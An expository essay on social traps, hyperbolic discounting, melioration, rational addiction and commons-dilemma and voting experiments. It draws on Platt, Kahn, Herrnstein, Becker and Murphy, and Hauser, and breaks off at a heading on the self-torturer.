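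The *invisible chain* is a loop among a few people. A married couple repeats the same quarrel about the temperature of the room, each provoking the other's usual reply. In an example that Platt took from the psychiatrist Eric Berne, an alcoholic has a long-suffering wife, a best friend and a bartender, and each person's responses support those of the others. Platt suggested that over a lifetime such loops may form what people call character.

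None of these patterns is bad in itself, and Platt compared them with the repeating chemical cycles that keep an organism alive. Two players who settle into steady cooperation are as locked in as two who settle into conflict, and he gave Canada and the United States as an example of cooperation. He also used *lock-in* more broadly than the sense in which earlier steps have made going back costly or impossible. His use covers the couple, who could stop quarrelling tomorrow at no expense, as well as a town whose railway has sold its coaches and that would have to pay to restore the trains.

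In a *nested trap*, several of these patterns maintain the same behaviour. An alcoholic's body needs alcohol, his family and friends take part in the loop, the corner bar and the liquor industry depend on drinkers, and much of the country does business over drinks. A clinic might cure the physical need, but he would go home to the other pressures. Platt analysed gangs and violence on television in the same way, and expected nested traps to be much harder to solve than simple ones. That seems plausible for alcohol, but he offered no measure of how strong each loop is. As evidence that competition among the media is an invisible fist, he cited the closure of hundreds of newspapers and magazines over twenty years. The closures show that competition was fierce, but not that it produced the violence.

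### Cross and Guyer's classification

In their 1980 book, Cross and Guyer kept the three types of trap that a person can fall into alone: time-delay, ignorance and sliding-reinforcer traps. They divided traps involving other people into externality traps and collective traps, and added hybrid traps for combinations.

Externality traps are the useful addition, because they differ from collective traps in who would agree to a rule. A factory that empties waste into a river gains while the fishermen downstream lose, and the fishermen do no comparable harm to the factory. In a collective trap, such as the pasture, everybody both causes the harm and suffers from it. All the herdsmen would gain from a limit that bound them all, so they might vote for it unanimously. The factory would lose from a ban on dumping and would oppose it unless somebody paid it to stop. The factory's case is also not a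 social dilemma by Dawes's definition, because the factory is not better off when everyone behaves well.

The mattress example is similar to the river one, because a driver who has already passed the mattress gains nothing by removing it, and the drivers behind him have no way to pay him to stop.

The phrase "social trap" has since acquired another meaning. Rothstein (2005), in *Social Traps and the Problem of Trust*, used it for situations where people cannot cooperate because they distrust one another, although cooperation would benefit them all. His examples include pervasive corruption and the misuse of social insurance. Someone in a corrupt town may pay bribes he doesn't find rewarding, only because he expects everyone else to pay. Platt saw something similar in his institute's games, where players found it almost impossible to keep cooperating with an opponent who kept betraying them.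 For Platt, though, distrust was only one way into a trap, and a person could be trapped by smoking without distrusting anyone.

### The declining railway as a test

On a fine morning (S), a traveller drives (B) and arrives sooner (R_S+). Some years later, there is no train to take when it snows (R_L−). The result for the individual also conflicts with the result for the group. In Platt's version, even the reward for driving declines, because so many people switch from the train that they end up in traffic jams.

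His account claims that worse service and fewer passengers reinforced each other, and that everyone in the traffic jam would rather have the railway back. The first claim can be true without the second. As more households got telephones, for example, telegraph offices lost customers and closed, which gave the remaining customers another reason to telephone, but few people would have paid to keep the telegram.

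The 1,000 residents on the imaginary line lose by its closure if it costs $100,000 a year to keep open but gain if it costs $150,000, so only the first case is a social trap. In both cases, the traveller faces the same choice on any given morning and gets the same reward for driving, and the decline may look the same from the platform.

Anyone who calls the Ithaca railway a trap is describing the incentives travellers faced, not judging the travellers, and is also claiming that the loss of the railway outweighed the savings. Nobody has established that second claim, because Kahn knew only what he himself would have pledged to keep the railway.

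### A cost that someone foresees and accepts

A couple who borrow to buy a house get a home at once and then make payments for 25 years. In Platt's notation, their loan has the same form as the smoker's habit, R_S+ followed by R_L−, although most people would call the loan a reasonable bargain.

Platt recognised that some bad outcomes are not traps. He excluded many fights and conflicts of interest, as well as business failures "where there was an expectation of risk from the beginning". But he gave no general rule for telling traps from other bad outcomes, and whether people foresaw the harm is not enough to decide. Costanza and colleagues (2017) point out that addicts often know what a drug is doing to them and keep taking it. Dawes noted that people may discount a known harm because it is far away, in the spirit of "we'll jump off that bridge when we come to it".

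A better rule, which borrows Kahn's distinction between small and large decisions, is that a situation is a trap if a person who saw all the rewards and drawbacks of the series together would not choose it. The couple would choose the house with its payments. A smoker who has tried several times to quit would not choose forty years of smoking with its risks, even though he chooses the next cigarette.

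One weakness of the rule is that its answer can change over time. A man may say at twenty that the pleasure of a habit is worth the risk and at sixty that it was not. Calling him trapped means judging that his later preferences should count over his earlier ones. Failed attempts to stop are firmer evidence of a trap, because they show that the younger man himself wanted to stop and could not. Without such attempts, difficulty in leaving is not enough to show that a situation is a trap. If house prices fall, a couple may be unable to sell their home without remaining in debt, but they have had bad luck with a risk they accepted, much like the owners of a failed business.

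Each member of a group may foresee a harm that the group never agreed to accept. A herdsman can know that the shared pasture is failing and still gain by adding a bull, though he never agreed to ruin the pasture. If the pasture's ten owners voted to graze it bare and sell the land for building, that would be a trade-off rather than a social trap.

### A cost that nobody could have known

Dawes mentions the insecticide DDT, whose benefits were evident immediately but whose disastrous effects took years to discover. A farmer who sprayed it in the early years got the reward but caused harm he could not have foreseen. His situation was a social trap, though calling it one does not imply he was at fault.

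The man with the loaded gun is different because he could have checked the chamber, so "trap" is too kind a word if it suggests that nobody could have avoided the result. His case also fits Platt's definition badly. He fires once, so no reward has taught him to repeat the act, and the harm is immediate. Platt said that traffic accidents are not traps, and this shooting looks very much like an accident. Platt might have replied that drivers know roads are dangerous, while this man thought he was running no risk. But the classification would then depend on what the person believed, which the notation does not include.

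Traps caused by ignorance can also change type as people learn more. Once researchers had established the harm from DDT, a farmer who kept spraying was no longer ignorant. He still got the better crop, but much of the damage fell on other people and on wildlife, so he was now in an externality trap. A warning could no longer free him, because he already knew about the harm.

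## Costs that come later: how one person is trapped

A warning can also fail when the person who hears it is the only one who will be harmed. Many smokers know that smoking may harm them and wish they could stop, but they continue. One explanation is that they give the later harm too little weight. Another is that they compare the immediate rewards of their options and overlook how today's choice changes tomorrow's rewards. Some economists reply that smokers have weighed everything and accepted the harm, in which case they aren't trapped.

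### Exponential and hyperbolic discounting

To *discount* a future benefit or cost is to give it less weight than a present one. An *exponential* discounter takes off the same fraction for each day of delay. If that fraction is a tenth, 100 dollars tomorrow is worth 90 to him now, and 100 dollars the day after is worth 81. A *hyperbolic* discounter divides the amount by a number that grows steadily with the delay:

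value = amount / (1 + *k* × days)

With *k* = 0.2, 100 dollars received in five days is worth 50 dollars now. It takes another ten days of delay to halve the value again, to 25 dollars, so value falls fast at first and then slowly.

Suppose a man can have a night out on credit that is worth 10 to him, and the bill, which comes 20 days later, will hurt him by 30. He knows all this. Tonight the enjoyment counts in full, but the delay shrinks the bill to 30 / (1 + 0.2 × 20) = 6, so he goes out. If a friend had asked him 30 days earlier, the enjoyment would have been worth 10 / 7 = 1.43 and the bill, then 50 days off, would have counted as 30 / 11 = 2.73, so he would have refused. This change of mind, caused only by the passing of time, is a *preference reversal*.

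An exponential discounter who takes off about 7.7 percent a day also feels tonight's bill as 6, but he behaves differently beforehand.

| Days until the night out | Hyperbolic: benefit and cost | Choice | Exponential: benefit and cost | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.43 and 2.73 | refuses | 0.89 and 0.54 | goes |
| 5 | 5.00 and 5.00 | undecided | 6.69 and 4.01 | goes |
| 0 | 10.00 and 6.00 | goes | 10.00 and 6.00 | goes |

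For the exponential discounter, each day of delay shrinks the benefit and the cost by the same proportion, so the larger one stays larger. He may be reckless, but he never goes back on his plans. Both men are equally impatient about tonight's bill, so the hyperbolic discounter's reversal comes from the shape of his curve.

### When the choice comes every day

Suppose the man gets the same offer every evening. He goes each time because 10 is more than 6. For 20 days he enjoys himself and pays nothing. After that a bill arrives every day, so each day he gains 10 and loses 30. After 100 evenings he has had 1,000 in enjoyment and run up 3,000 in bills.

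He does intend to stop. Tomorrow's night out is worth 8.33 to him against a cost of 5.77, so he expects to go, but one six days away is worth 4.55 against a cost of 4.84, so he expects to stay at home. On any evening, he therefore intends to carry on for a few more days and stop within the week, but six days later he still has the same intention.

Stopping would also feel bad at first. The bills for the last 20 evenings would still arrive, so he would lose 30 a day with no enjoyment to offset it, compared with a net loss of 20 a day before he stopped. If he judged the decision by how those weeks felt, he would conclude that it had made things worse.

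Suppose instead that he must choose tonight between going out on all of the next 30 evenings and on none of them. The discounted enjoyment adds up to 101.7 and the discounted bills to 119.9, so he refuses. Yet he would accept each of those evenings as it came, just as Kahn's travellers would have voted for the train and still driven. At this rate of discounting he refuses any block of 17 evenings or more but accepts a block of 16, so deciding a week or two at a time would not stop him.

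The psychiatrist Ainslie (2013) argued in *Intertemporal Bargaining in Addiction* that people control unstable preferences by treating a present choice as a prediction of their later ones. If the man believes that going out tonight means going out every night, he is in effect choosing for all those nights at once. This method stops working if he can persuade himself that tonight is an exception.

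### How well the hyperbola holds up

Animals switch to a smaller, sooner reward as it gets close, and so do people in many experiments. Ainslie notes that people regularly do this when the reward is a comfort, such as relief from a loud noise, or money offered over weeks, months or years. They did not do it when experimenters paid small sums during a single session. One likely reason is that people cannot spend the money until the session ends, so a delay of a few minutes makes no difference, whereas they enjoy quiet at once.

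The night-out example also depends on people discounting less when both dates are far away. In *Temporal discounting when the choice is between two delayed rewards*, Green, Myerson and Macaux had people choose between a smaller sum later and a larger sum even later. People discounted less when the wait for the smaller sum was longer, and a curve like a hyperbola fitted their choices well.

The simple formula usually fits people less well than animals. Raising either the whole denominator or just the delay to a power improves the fit. Green and Myerson's formula raises the whole denominator and Rachlin's raises just the delay, and each accounted for more than 99 percent of the variation in group data and 96 percent for the typical individual. Both allow reversals, so the choice between them matters little here. More importantly, people discount large sums less steeply than small ones, a pattern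 that studies of animals have not found, so no single *k* describes a person. If the same holds for costs, the man would discount his bill of 30 less than the formula assumes and would be harder to trap.

*Reassessing intertemporal choice* (2015) reports that people's impatience in the laboratory also comes at least partly from how researchers present the options. People came closer to the best possible return in a foraging task than in the standard choice between a smaller reward sooner and a larger one later. Researchers also often collect all of a person's choices in one sitting. Someone may prefer 100 dollars today to 110 next week, but 110 dollars in 53 weeks to 100 in 52. Those answers fit a hyperbolic discount curve, but they don't show that he will change his mind when the year is up. The evidence for the shape of the curve is therefore stronger than the evidence that people reverse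 their own plans because of it.

### Melioration and internalities

*Melioration* is the habit of choosing whatever is more rewarding at the moment while ignoring how the choice changes later rewards. *Utility Maximization and Melioration* (Herrnstein, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1993) illustrates it with a person who lives on free hamburger and caviar. Hamburger always tastes the same to him, but caviar loses its appeal the more of it he has eaten lately. To get the most pleasure over time, he would have to ration the caviar to keep it special. A meliorator instead eats caviar whenever it tastes better than hamburger, so he keeps eating it until it tastes no better and loses a lasting source of pleasure.

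The damage he does to his own later meals is an *internality*, an effect of a person's present choice on his later welfare that he ignores when choosing. The word adapts "externality", with the person's later self in place of a neighbour. Herrnstein and colleagues used a number, μ, to measure how far someone takes this effect into account. It multiplies the effect of today's choice on later satisfaction, and is 1 for a person who counts the effect in full and 0 for a pure meliorator. The hyperbolic man counted a bill 20 days away at a fifth of its size, whereas a pure meliorator would ignore harm that came even a minute later.

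They also described a workaholic who neglects his family. As his evenings at home become less pleasant, the office becomes more attractive by comparison, so he neglects his family even more. In *Melioration*, Herrnstein and Prelec (1991) applied the idea to exercise, saving and lottery tickets, and claimed that choices spread over time can be predictably poor by a person's own standards.

People may meliorate because they don't notice the internality or can't work out what to do about it, which Herrnstein and colleagues called cognitive reasons. They may also meliorate for motivational reasons, when they understand the internality but find the better immediate payoff too tempting.

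### The money machine

The 1993 experiments were designed to separate these causes. Volunteers at Harvard and the University of Chicago pressed one of two keys on a computer, and each press dropped a coin from a hopper on the screen. They typically earned about ten dollars in an hour or less.

In one version every coin was worth a cent, and the time it took to fall depended on *r*, the share of the last ten presses that had gone to the right-hand key. A coin on the right took 4*r* + 2 seconds and a coin on the left took 4*r* + 4. Pressing right instead of left saved two seconds on that coin but raised *r* by a tenth, which added 0.4 seconds to each of the next ten coins, or four seconds in all. A person who always pressed right waited six seconds for each coin and earned 150 coins in the 15 minutes allowed, while a person who always pressed left waited four seconds and earned 225. The payoffs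 are like those of the shared pasture, except that the player's choice slows his own next ten coins.

In another version the coins differed in value: the right key paid 1.2 − 0.6*r* cents and the left key paid 0.9 − 0.6*r*. As before, always pressing right earned two thirds as much as always pressing left. The researchers also used curved payoffs, modelled on the workaholic and caviar examples, for which the best strategy mixed the two keys. They scored each person on a scale where 1 means choosing exactly as a meliorator would and 0 means, in the versions with straight-line payoffs, earning the most possible.

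| Experiment | Condition | Average melioration score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Coin value, workaholic payoffs, 64 people | payoffs depend on last 6 presses | 0.17 |
| | last 20 presses | 0.31 |
| 2. Coin value, caviar payoffs, 16 people, first session | last 6 presses | 0.47 |
| | last 20 presses | 0.73 |
| 3. Right key always ahead, 44 people | keys differ in coin value | 0.31 |
| | keys differ in waiting time | 0.78 |
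| 4. Waiting time, earning coins, 64 people | last 3 presses | 0.46 |
| | last 10 presses | 0.85 |
| 5. Waiting time, last 10 presses, 36 people | no hint | 0.86 |
| | vague hint | 0.73 |
| | strong hint | 0.40 |

People meliorated more when the payoffs depended on a longer stretch of their past, though the difference disappeared in the second session of experiment 2. A score near 0.5 can also come from pressing roughly at random, as some people seem to have done.

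The contrast in experiment 3 is the most surprising, because meliorating cost the same share of earnings in both conditions. The screen showed the value of a coin as a number, but people had to judge the seconds for themselves. Herrnstein and colleagues thought impatience might also play a part, since people feel a wait at once and spend money later. To test this, they also ran sessions in experiment 4 in which every coin took a cent away. In these sessions, an impatient player who went for the quick coin saved money by slowing his later losses. People did slightly better in them, but the difference could have been chance (*p* = 0.07).

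In experiment 5, the strong hint identified the key that sped up both hoppers and the key that slowed them down. Only three of the 12 people who received it came close to the highest possible earnings, and two still meliorated. Some said they had not fully believed the hint, or that their own results seemed to contradict it. Several others pressed the wrong key more than a quarter of the time, yet could state a sensible rule afterwards. Without a hint, nobody came near the best strategy or could describe it.

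So most of the melioration on the money machine came from ignorance, one of Platt's routes into a one-person trap. Only the strong-hint group resembles the smoker who has read the warning, and its 12 members were playing for a few dollars, with consequences that lasted under a minute. The results are still consistent with earlier work. In a similar experiment in 1986, none of 17 people found the best strategy, and all but one mostly chose the key that paid off faster. In typical experiments of this kind, rats and pigeons miss between a quarter and a third of the available rewards.

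### Choosing in groups

Howard Rachlin, a psychologist who studied self-control, thought that people and animals choose better when they choose a pattern of acts rather than one act at a time. He and a colleague gave four hungry pigeons a choice between 2.5 seconds of access to grain after half a second and 4.5 seconds of access after 3.5 seconds. When a single peck determined the meal, the birds strongly preferred the smaller, sooner one. The experimenters then made only the 31st peck count. A bird that began on the key for the larger meal now tended to stay there, and a bird switched on the 31st peck after 30 in a row on that key only once.

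Kudadjie-Gyamfi and Rachlin (1996), in *Temporal Patterning in Choice among Delayed Outcomes*, tested the idea on people using a version of the money machine. Participants chose between two identical buttons, and the one with the better immediate return made both options worse later. When choices came in clusters separated by pauses, people chose the button with the better long-run return more often than when choices were evenly spaced.

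A cluster may help because a person sees the effect of one press on the next before the pause, or because he begins to think of the cluster as one decision. Rachlin preferred the second sort of explanation, and said that breaking a pattern means losing something. It is hard to say what the pigeons would have lost, since they could have pecked either key 30 times without penalty.

### Kahn's phrase and health

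In 2000 the psychologists Warren Bickel and Lisa Marsch titled a chapter "The Tyranny of Small Decisions" in a book on health and behavioural economics, whose other chapters covered smoking, obesity, exercise, gambling and delays in seeing a doctor. The phrase suits these subjects because people decide about one cigarette, meal or walk at a time.

Smoking poses a different problem from the railway, however, because a smoker, unlike a traveller at Ithaca, makes every decision in the series himself. He lacks a way to make his decision about smoking as a whole control his decision about the next cigarette.

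If small decisions do harm because people look only a short way ahead, addicts should look less far ahead than others. *It will be worth it, in the end*, a 2026 paper on choices over time, cites a study that asked people to finish a story about a man called Bill who wakes up and thinks about his future. Heroin addicts wrote about the next nine days on average, while comparable people who weren't addicted wrote about the next 4.7 years. *Observed and Normative Discount Functions in Addiction and other Diseases* reports that people with addictions discount delayed rewards more steeply than others do, and discount the drug they use more steeply than money. Many of these studies used imaginary rewards, and they leave open whether a short horizon leads to addiction or addiction shortens the horizon. Poverty or illness might also shorten anyone's horizon.

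### The reply that addiction is rational

In *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, the economists Becker and Murphy (1988) rejected the idea that addicts must be making a mistake. They defined rationality as a consistent plan to maximise satisfaction over time. A smoker in their model knows that a cigarette today will strengthen his wish for one tomorrow and may harm him later, and he takes both into account before lighting it.

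Past smoking makes present smoking more satisfying, so a moderate habit can be unstable. A small increase can gradually lead to heavy smoking, and a small decrease can lead to quitting. From this, Becker and Murphy derived several behaviors that look irrational, including binges and ending a strong addiction "cold turkey", so neither is evidence against their theory.

The long delay doesn't create the trap either. Someone who discounts exponentially at 5 percent a year gives a harm 40 years away about a seventh of its full weight, so at twenty he might accept it knowingly. The exponential man in the example also went out every night, but he had planned to. He isn't trapped under the rule that a trap is a series of choices a person would refuse if he saw it whole. Steep discounting among addicts doesn't refute this account, because an exponential discounter can discount at any rate.

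The theory predicts that smokers respond to future prices. A person who expects cigarettes to cost more next year has a reason to cut down now, so that their habit is weaker when the price goes up. *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, by the economists Gruber and Köszegi, found that the earlier evidence for this was very fragile. They ran a new test using state cigarette tax increases that legislators had passed but that had not yet taken effect, and found that smoking fell once the increases had been announced.

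This is good evidence against pure melioration in smokers, since a meliorator would ignore a tax until he had to pay it. But a hyperbolic discounter who looks ahead would also have some reason to cut down early, so the test doesn't separate him from Becker and Murphy's smoker. The difference matters for policy. If smokers plan consistently, the government should tax cigarettes only for the harm they do to other people, but if smokers ignore internalities, a tax might benefit the smokers themselves.

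Better evidence comes from what people do to restrain themselves. A hyperbolic discounter may ask a friend a week in advance to lock up his cigarettes, but a consistent planner has no use for this because he already smokes as much as he planned to. The philosopher Jon Elster similarly objected that Becker's approach does not allow for the many addicts who are torn about their habit and want more control over it. A defender of Becker can explain a first failed attempt to quit by saying that the smoker has only discovered how hard it is, but this explanation is less convincing for a fifth.

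Experiments can also compare people's choices with a known best plan, which nobody can do for a real smoker. *A quasi-hyperbolic discounting approach to smoking behavior* summarises work by the economists Fehr and Zych, who found that addicts systematically consumed more than the optimum and attributed this to how strongly addictive goods attract attention.

The two accounts may suit different smokers. Chaloupka (1990), in *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking*, estimated demand separately by age and education, and found that younger and less educated people behaved much more myopically, giving the future less weight. In Becker and Murphy's terms, this may be only a stronger preference for the present, which a person is entitled to have. But people usually start smoking young, when they are least likely to have weighed the later harm.

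## Experiments that separate delay from sharing

Players used the money machine alone, so one who chose badly harmed only himself. In a group, as on Hardin's pasture, much of the harm falls on others. Researchers can measure how much of the damage delay and sharing each cause by changing one and keeping the other fixed.

### Why a patient player might still overdraw

Suppose a pool holds up to 60 points, and after each round the points left in it grow by a third. If the players take 15 points a round, the remaining 45 grow back to 60, so they can take 15 in every round. If they take 16, the remaining 44 grow to only 58.7, and in the next round they must take about 1.33 points fewer than 15 for the pool to grow back to 60.

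A person who has the pool to himself and takes an extra point now loses 1.33 points in the next round. He will do this only if he is impatient or has not worked out how the pool grows. If three players share that loss equally, the one who took the extra point loses 0.44 of a point and ends up 0.56 ahead. With six players, he loses 0.22 and ends up 0.78 ahead. So a patient player who understands the pool will still overdraw it if he shares it and cares only about his own points.

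### Pools that students shared

Brechner, at Arizona State University, ran the first experimental test of Platt's ideas and published it in 1977. Groups of students pressed buttons to take points from a common pool, and the points counted towards the experimental credit they needed for their introductory psychology course. A lighted display showed how many points remained. The pool refilled more slowly as the players drained it, and Brechner told them that the game would end if they emptied it. If a group took points at a moderate pace, everyone in it could earn a whole semester's credit.

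Groups whose members could talk to each other kept the pool better supplied. In 2010, Lazem and Gračanin rebuilt the game in Second Life, an online virtual world, and again found that communication helped. One weakness of the original game is that extra credit is worth little to a student who already has enough, whereas a fisherman can always sell another fish.

Talking does not change the points or shorten the delay. It may help because players can make promises and learn what the others intend, or because someone who understands the game explains it to the rest. Edney and Harper's 1978 experiment makes it less likely that the second explanation fully accounts for the benefit. Their players could harvest points quickly, which would destroy the pool early, or hold back and make it last. The experimenters explained that quick harvesting was self-defeating, but most groups did it anyway, even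 when also given a harvesting strategy that would have saved the pool. Groups that could communicate generally managed the pool better, and their members earned more.

A lone player on the money machine could follow a hint if he believed it, but if only one member of a group follows good advice, he leaves more points for the others to take.

Open Textbooks for Hong Kong describes a simpler game that Edney used later. Players sat round a bowl of metal nuts and tried to collect as many as they could, while the experimenter doubled the number left in the bowl every ten seconds. In 65 percent of groups, the players emptied the bowl before the first refill. Each player probably expected the others to grab the nuts first, though some may have treated the game as a contest. Impatience is an unlikely explanation, since the first refill was only ten seconds away.

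In an experiment by Stern (1976), summarised by Sattler (1988) in *Solving Social Dilemmas*, 48 undergraduates in groups of four chose between driving alone and joining a car pool. Detailed information about the long-term consequences led more of them to join, but short messages did not. Higher petrol costs also led more students to join, and made the group's petrol last longer.

Hine (1990), in *The Commons Dilemma*, combined the results of more than 20 years of such research. He found especially robust relationships between how well groups managed a resource and five factors: information, suggested strategies, communication, group size and feedback about the state of the pool. This is compatible with Edney and Harper's result, because information can improve a group's management but not enough to save the pool.

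Hine also explained why the usual measures can mislead. A group that takes all 60 points from the invented pool in the first round earns the same total as a group that takes six points a round for ten rounds, so researchers cannot tell greed from excessive caution by the total harvest. If they count how many rounds the pool lasts, the cautious group gets a perfect score, although it could have earned at least 150 points. In most of these experiments, researchers told participants both to harvest as much as possible and to make the pool last as long as possible, so cautious players may just have been following the second instruction.

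### One player compared with three or six

In 1983 Messick and McClelland compared people managing a pool alone with groups managing one together. They called the conflict between present and later interests a *temporal trap* and kept "social trap" for the conflict between a person and a group. Platt had used "social trap" for both. According to Sattler, 56 introductory psychology students, playing alone or in groups of three or six, tried to take as many points as possible from a regenerating pool without emptying it. The lone players faced only the delay, while the groups also had to share.

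Lone players made the pool last longer than groups did, which is consistent with the calculations for the invented pool. Both lone players and groups faced delay, so the comparison measures the added effect of sharing but not how much delay matters when a pool is shared.

| | Harm comes at once | Harm comes later |
|---|---|---|
| **One player** | no trap | Messick and McClelland's lone players |
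| **Several players** | one round of the prisoner's dilemma | Messick and McClelland's groups |

To measure the effect of delay within groups, researchers would need to run the same shared-pool game twice with the same number of players, once with an immediate penalty for overdrawing and once with a delayed one. A prisoner's dilemma has different payoffs from a shared pool, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of delay.

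Sharing a pool tempts people to take too much, but it also leaves them unsure how much the others will take. Six players who all want to save the pool may therefore still empty it. In the invented pool, the sustainable share for each of six players is 2.5 points, and if everyone guesses four, the pool shrinks without anybody being greedy. Either temptation or uncertainty could explain why the groups' pools ran out sooner. The sample was also small, since 24 students make only four groups of six and each group produces one result.

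According to Sattler, the pool regained a third of the points that players had just withdrawn. If he has the rule right, no steady harvest could have sustained the pool, because it shrank by two thirds of whatever the players took. Players could then have made it last longer only by taking points more slowly, and even the most patient player could have taken only about one and a half times the starting amount. In the more usual design, growth depends on the number of points left.

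Larger groups sometimes cooperate more than smaller ones. In 2008 Urlacher reported this result from an experiment in which groups played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against other groups and each group made its decisions democratically.

### Leaving a pool to strangers

*Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment in which overuse harmed later players rather than the people responsible. Five people, called a generation, shared a pool of 100 units, and each could take between 0 and 20. If they took 50 or fewer in total, the pool refilled for another five people. If they took more, every later generation got nothing. After each generation there was an 80 percent chance of another, so a game lasted five generations on average.

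A group gained nothing by preserving the pool, and each member earned the most by taking 20 units, whatever the others did. But over five generations, groups that each took 50 units would collect 250 in total, compared with 100 if the first group emptied the pool.

The researchers recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. Participants got 50 cents for taking part and could earn up to a dollar more, so a player who held back to 10 units gave up 50 cents. The researchers excluded nearly half of the recruits for failing quizzes on the rules.

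The experiment started with 20 pools in which people chose separately how much to take. Although 68 percent of participants took 10 units or fewer, only 4 of the 18 pools that went on to a second generation were still full for it. Two were still full for the third generation, and none for the fourth.

In another 20 pools, each of the five people proposed an amount, and everyone had to take the median proposal. All 20 pools survived until their games ended.

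Much of the difference comes from how choices are counted. Suppose each person has a 68 percent chance of choosing 10 units and otherwise chooses 20. If the choices are added up, all five people have to choose 10 to save the pool, which happens in 0.68⁵, or about 15 percent, of groups. If the median decides, only three of the five have to choose 10, which happens in about 81 percent of groups. The share of people who held back also rose to 88 percent when they voted, which on the same assumptions would save the pool in 99 percent of groups.

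Hauser and colleagues suggest that the vote reassured *conditional cooperators*, people who will hold back if enough others do. A person who takes 10 units while his neighbours take 20 has given up 50 cents for nothing. A vote that binds everyone removes that risk.

They tested this by letting only three of the five people vote. Those three had to take the median of their own proposals, while the other two took whatever they liked without knowing the result. The researchers then simulated long games by drawing repeatedly from participants' decisions. After 15 generations, 84 percent of pools survived when the vote bound everyone, but only 1.5 percent did when two people were free to ignore it. If the chance of survival is the same in each generation, about three quarters of the remaining pools survived each time in the second case, but nearly all were eventually lost because a failed pool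 could not recover.

Voting was somewhat less effective when restraint required a larger sacrifice. Lowering the limit by 10 units reduced a pool's chance of survival by 14.6 percentage points, and lowering the chance of another generation by 10 percentage points reduced the pool's chance of survival by 4.6 points.

### Would people vote against the result of their own choices?

Kahn claimed that people might vote against the outcome that their separate purchases produce. Hauser and colleagues randomly assigned people to choose separately or to vote, so the difference in the shared resource's survival must come from the rule. But voting both changes how people choose and lets a majority overrule everyone else, and only the change in how people choose directly supports Kahn's claim.

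In *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*, Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023) separated the two effects in an experiment with 415 people. The limit was 40 units, and the chance of another generation was 70 percent. Half the participants knew the limit, and the others knew only that it lay between 30 and 50. Among groups that knew the limit, 2 of the 12 whose members chose separately preserved the pool, compared with 28 of the 32 that voted.

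The researchers then simulated many more groups from these decisions. They also treated the amounts that people had chosen separately as if they were votes. The table shows the percentage of simulated groups that preserved the pool.

| | Limit known | Limit uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Separate choices, added up | 19.1 | 8.1 |
| The same choices, counted as votes | 32.8 | 55.8 |
| Actual votes | 90.3 | 78.3 |

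When people knew the limit, the new way of counting raised survival by about 14 points, and the change in people's choices raised it by another 57. When the limit was uncertain, the new way of counting added about 48 points and the change in choices added about 22. The results with a known limit are good evidence for Kahn's claim, because most of the improvement came from people who asked for less when their request would apply to everyone. The size of each effect is less certain, because the figures for separate choices come from only 25 groups in all.

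A post on Practical Ethics, an Oxford blog, asked whether voting makes more people feel responsible for the future or gives confidence to people who already feel that way. Balmford and colleagues asked participants to guess what the others in their group would do. Without a vote, people's choices followed the average amount they expected others to take, and with a vote they followed the median they expected. This favours the second explanation, since people seem to have adjusted to what they thought would decide the outcome. They earned nothing for guessing accurately, though, and someone who means to take 20 units may find it comfortable to believe that everyone else will too.

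Kahn's travellers differ from these players in ways that matter for Kahn's claim. All the travellers drove in fine weather, whereas most of Hauser's players held back even when choosing separately, and only a minority emptied the pools. When the majority outvotes that minority, nobody is rejecting the result of his own choices. The players also knew exactly what would destroy the pool, and in a group of five a single person could make the difference, whereas a single traveller had no such influence over the railway.

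The travellers' choice was easier in other ways. They would have been voting to keep their own train, while Hauser's players gave up money for strangers. Hauser and colleagues point out that when a group itself benefits from restraint, even selfish members do best by voting for it, provided the vote binds them all. The hundred travellers were in that position, since each would have been $50 better off with the train.

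A vote can still lead to a poor decision. Balmford and colleagues cite experiments in which cooperation fell when people elected representatives to decide for them. They also cite work showing that voters often undervalue policies whose benefits come from changes in other people's behaviour. Townspeople voting on the Ithaca railway service might have undervalued it for this reason, since some of its benefits come from other people taking the train, which allows the company to run more trains. The experimental vote also gave everyone the same amount, whereas a vote on the trains would have set frequent travellers against people who never took one.

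### Applying the results to slow harms

Costanza (1987), in *Social traps and environmental policy*, argued that simple laboratory traps can teach people about real ones and how to escape them. This argument is strongest where sharing causes the trap. People emptied shared pools even when they understood the consequences, and experiments with random assignment showed that changing the rules could prevent this. A real fishery or pasture has many other features, but its users have the same reason to take too much as the people in the experiments.

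The experiments provide much less evidence about delay than about sharing. In Brechner's game, the harm came while the students were still playing. In Hauser's game, it came after the players had left and fell on people they would never meet. Neither game resembles smoking, which harms the smoker himself, but decades later. Ainslie noted that small payments within one session seldom tempt people to take the sooner reward. These games therefore probably understate the effect of a long delay, and the lone players' success with their pool is weak evidence that people manage slow harms well when they alone will bear them.

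Slow harms are also harder to see than a lighted display. Uncertainty about the limit made little difference in Balmford's experiment, but participants knew that a limit existed and that it lay between 30 and 50. Farmers who sprayed DDT in its early years did not know that there was any harm to limit. A better comparison would be a game in which only some pools have a limit and players are not told which kind they have.

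Laboratory experiments can also exaggerate a danger. In the game, a pool that players overdraw by one unit is gone for good, while many real resources decline gradually and can recover if people notice in time. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that later generations will probably be richer and may have technology that repairs some of the damage. Outside the experiment, people also care more about their own descendants than about anonymous strangers on a website, which might make them more careful than the players were.

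The participants were mostly American students or people who do small tasks online, playing for course credit or at most a dollar or so. Science for Peace's *Research Report* (1986) describes a two-year University of Toronto project that included professionals, business people and other employees as well as students, and found notable differences in how they played social-trap games. The exact share of people who hold back in one experiment is therefore a poor guide to what a town or an industry would do.

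Hauser and colleagues looked for a similar pattern outside the laboratory. Across 128 countries, more democratic governments had more sustainable energy policies, even after the researchers allowed for income, inequality, education, corruption and several other differences. But unlike the participants in the experiment, countries were not assigned their system of government at random, so democracies may differ from other countries in ways the researchers did not measure. Citizens of democracies also rarely vote on how much energy to use.

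## Can each step be reasonable when the sum is not?

Kahn and Platt thought the small choices in their examples were sensible. If they were right, a person can choose reasonably at every step and still reach an outcome he would reasonably have rejected. Philosophers have tested this claim on cases of one person acting alone and of large groups, and they disagree about whether every step in such a series is reasonable.

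### The self-torturer

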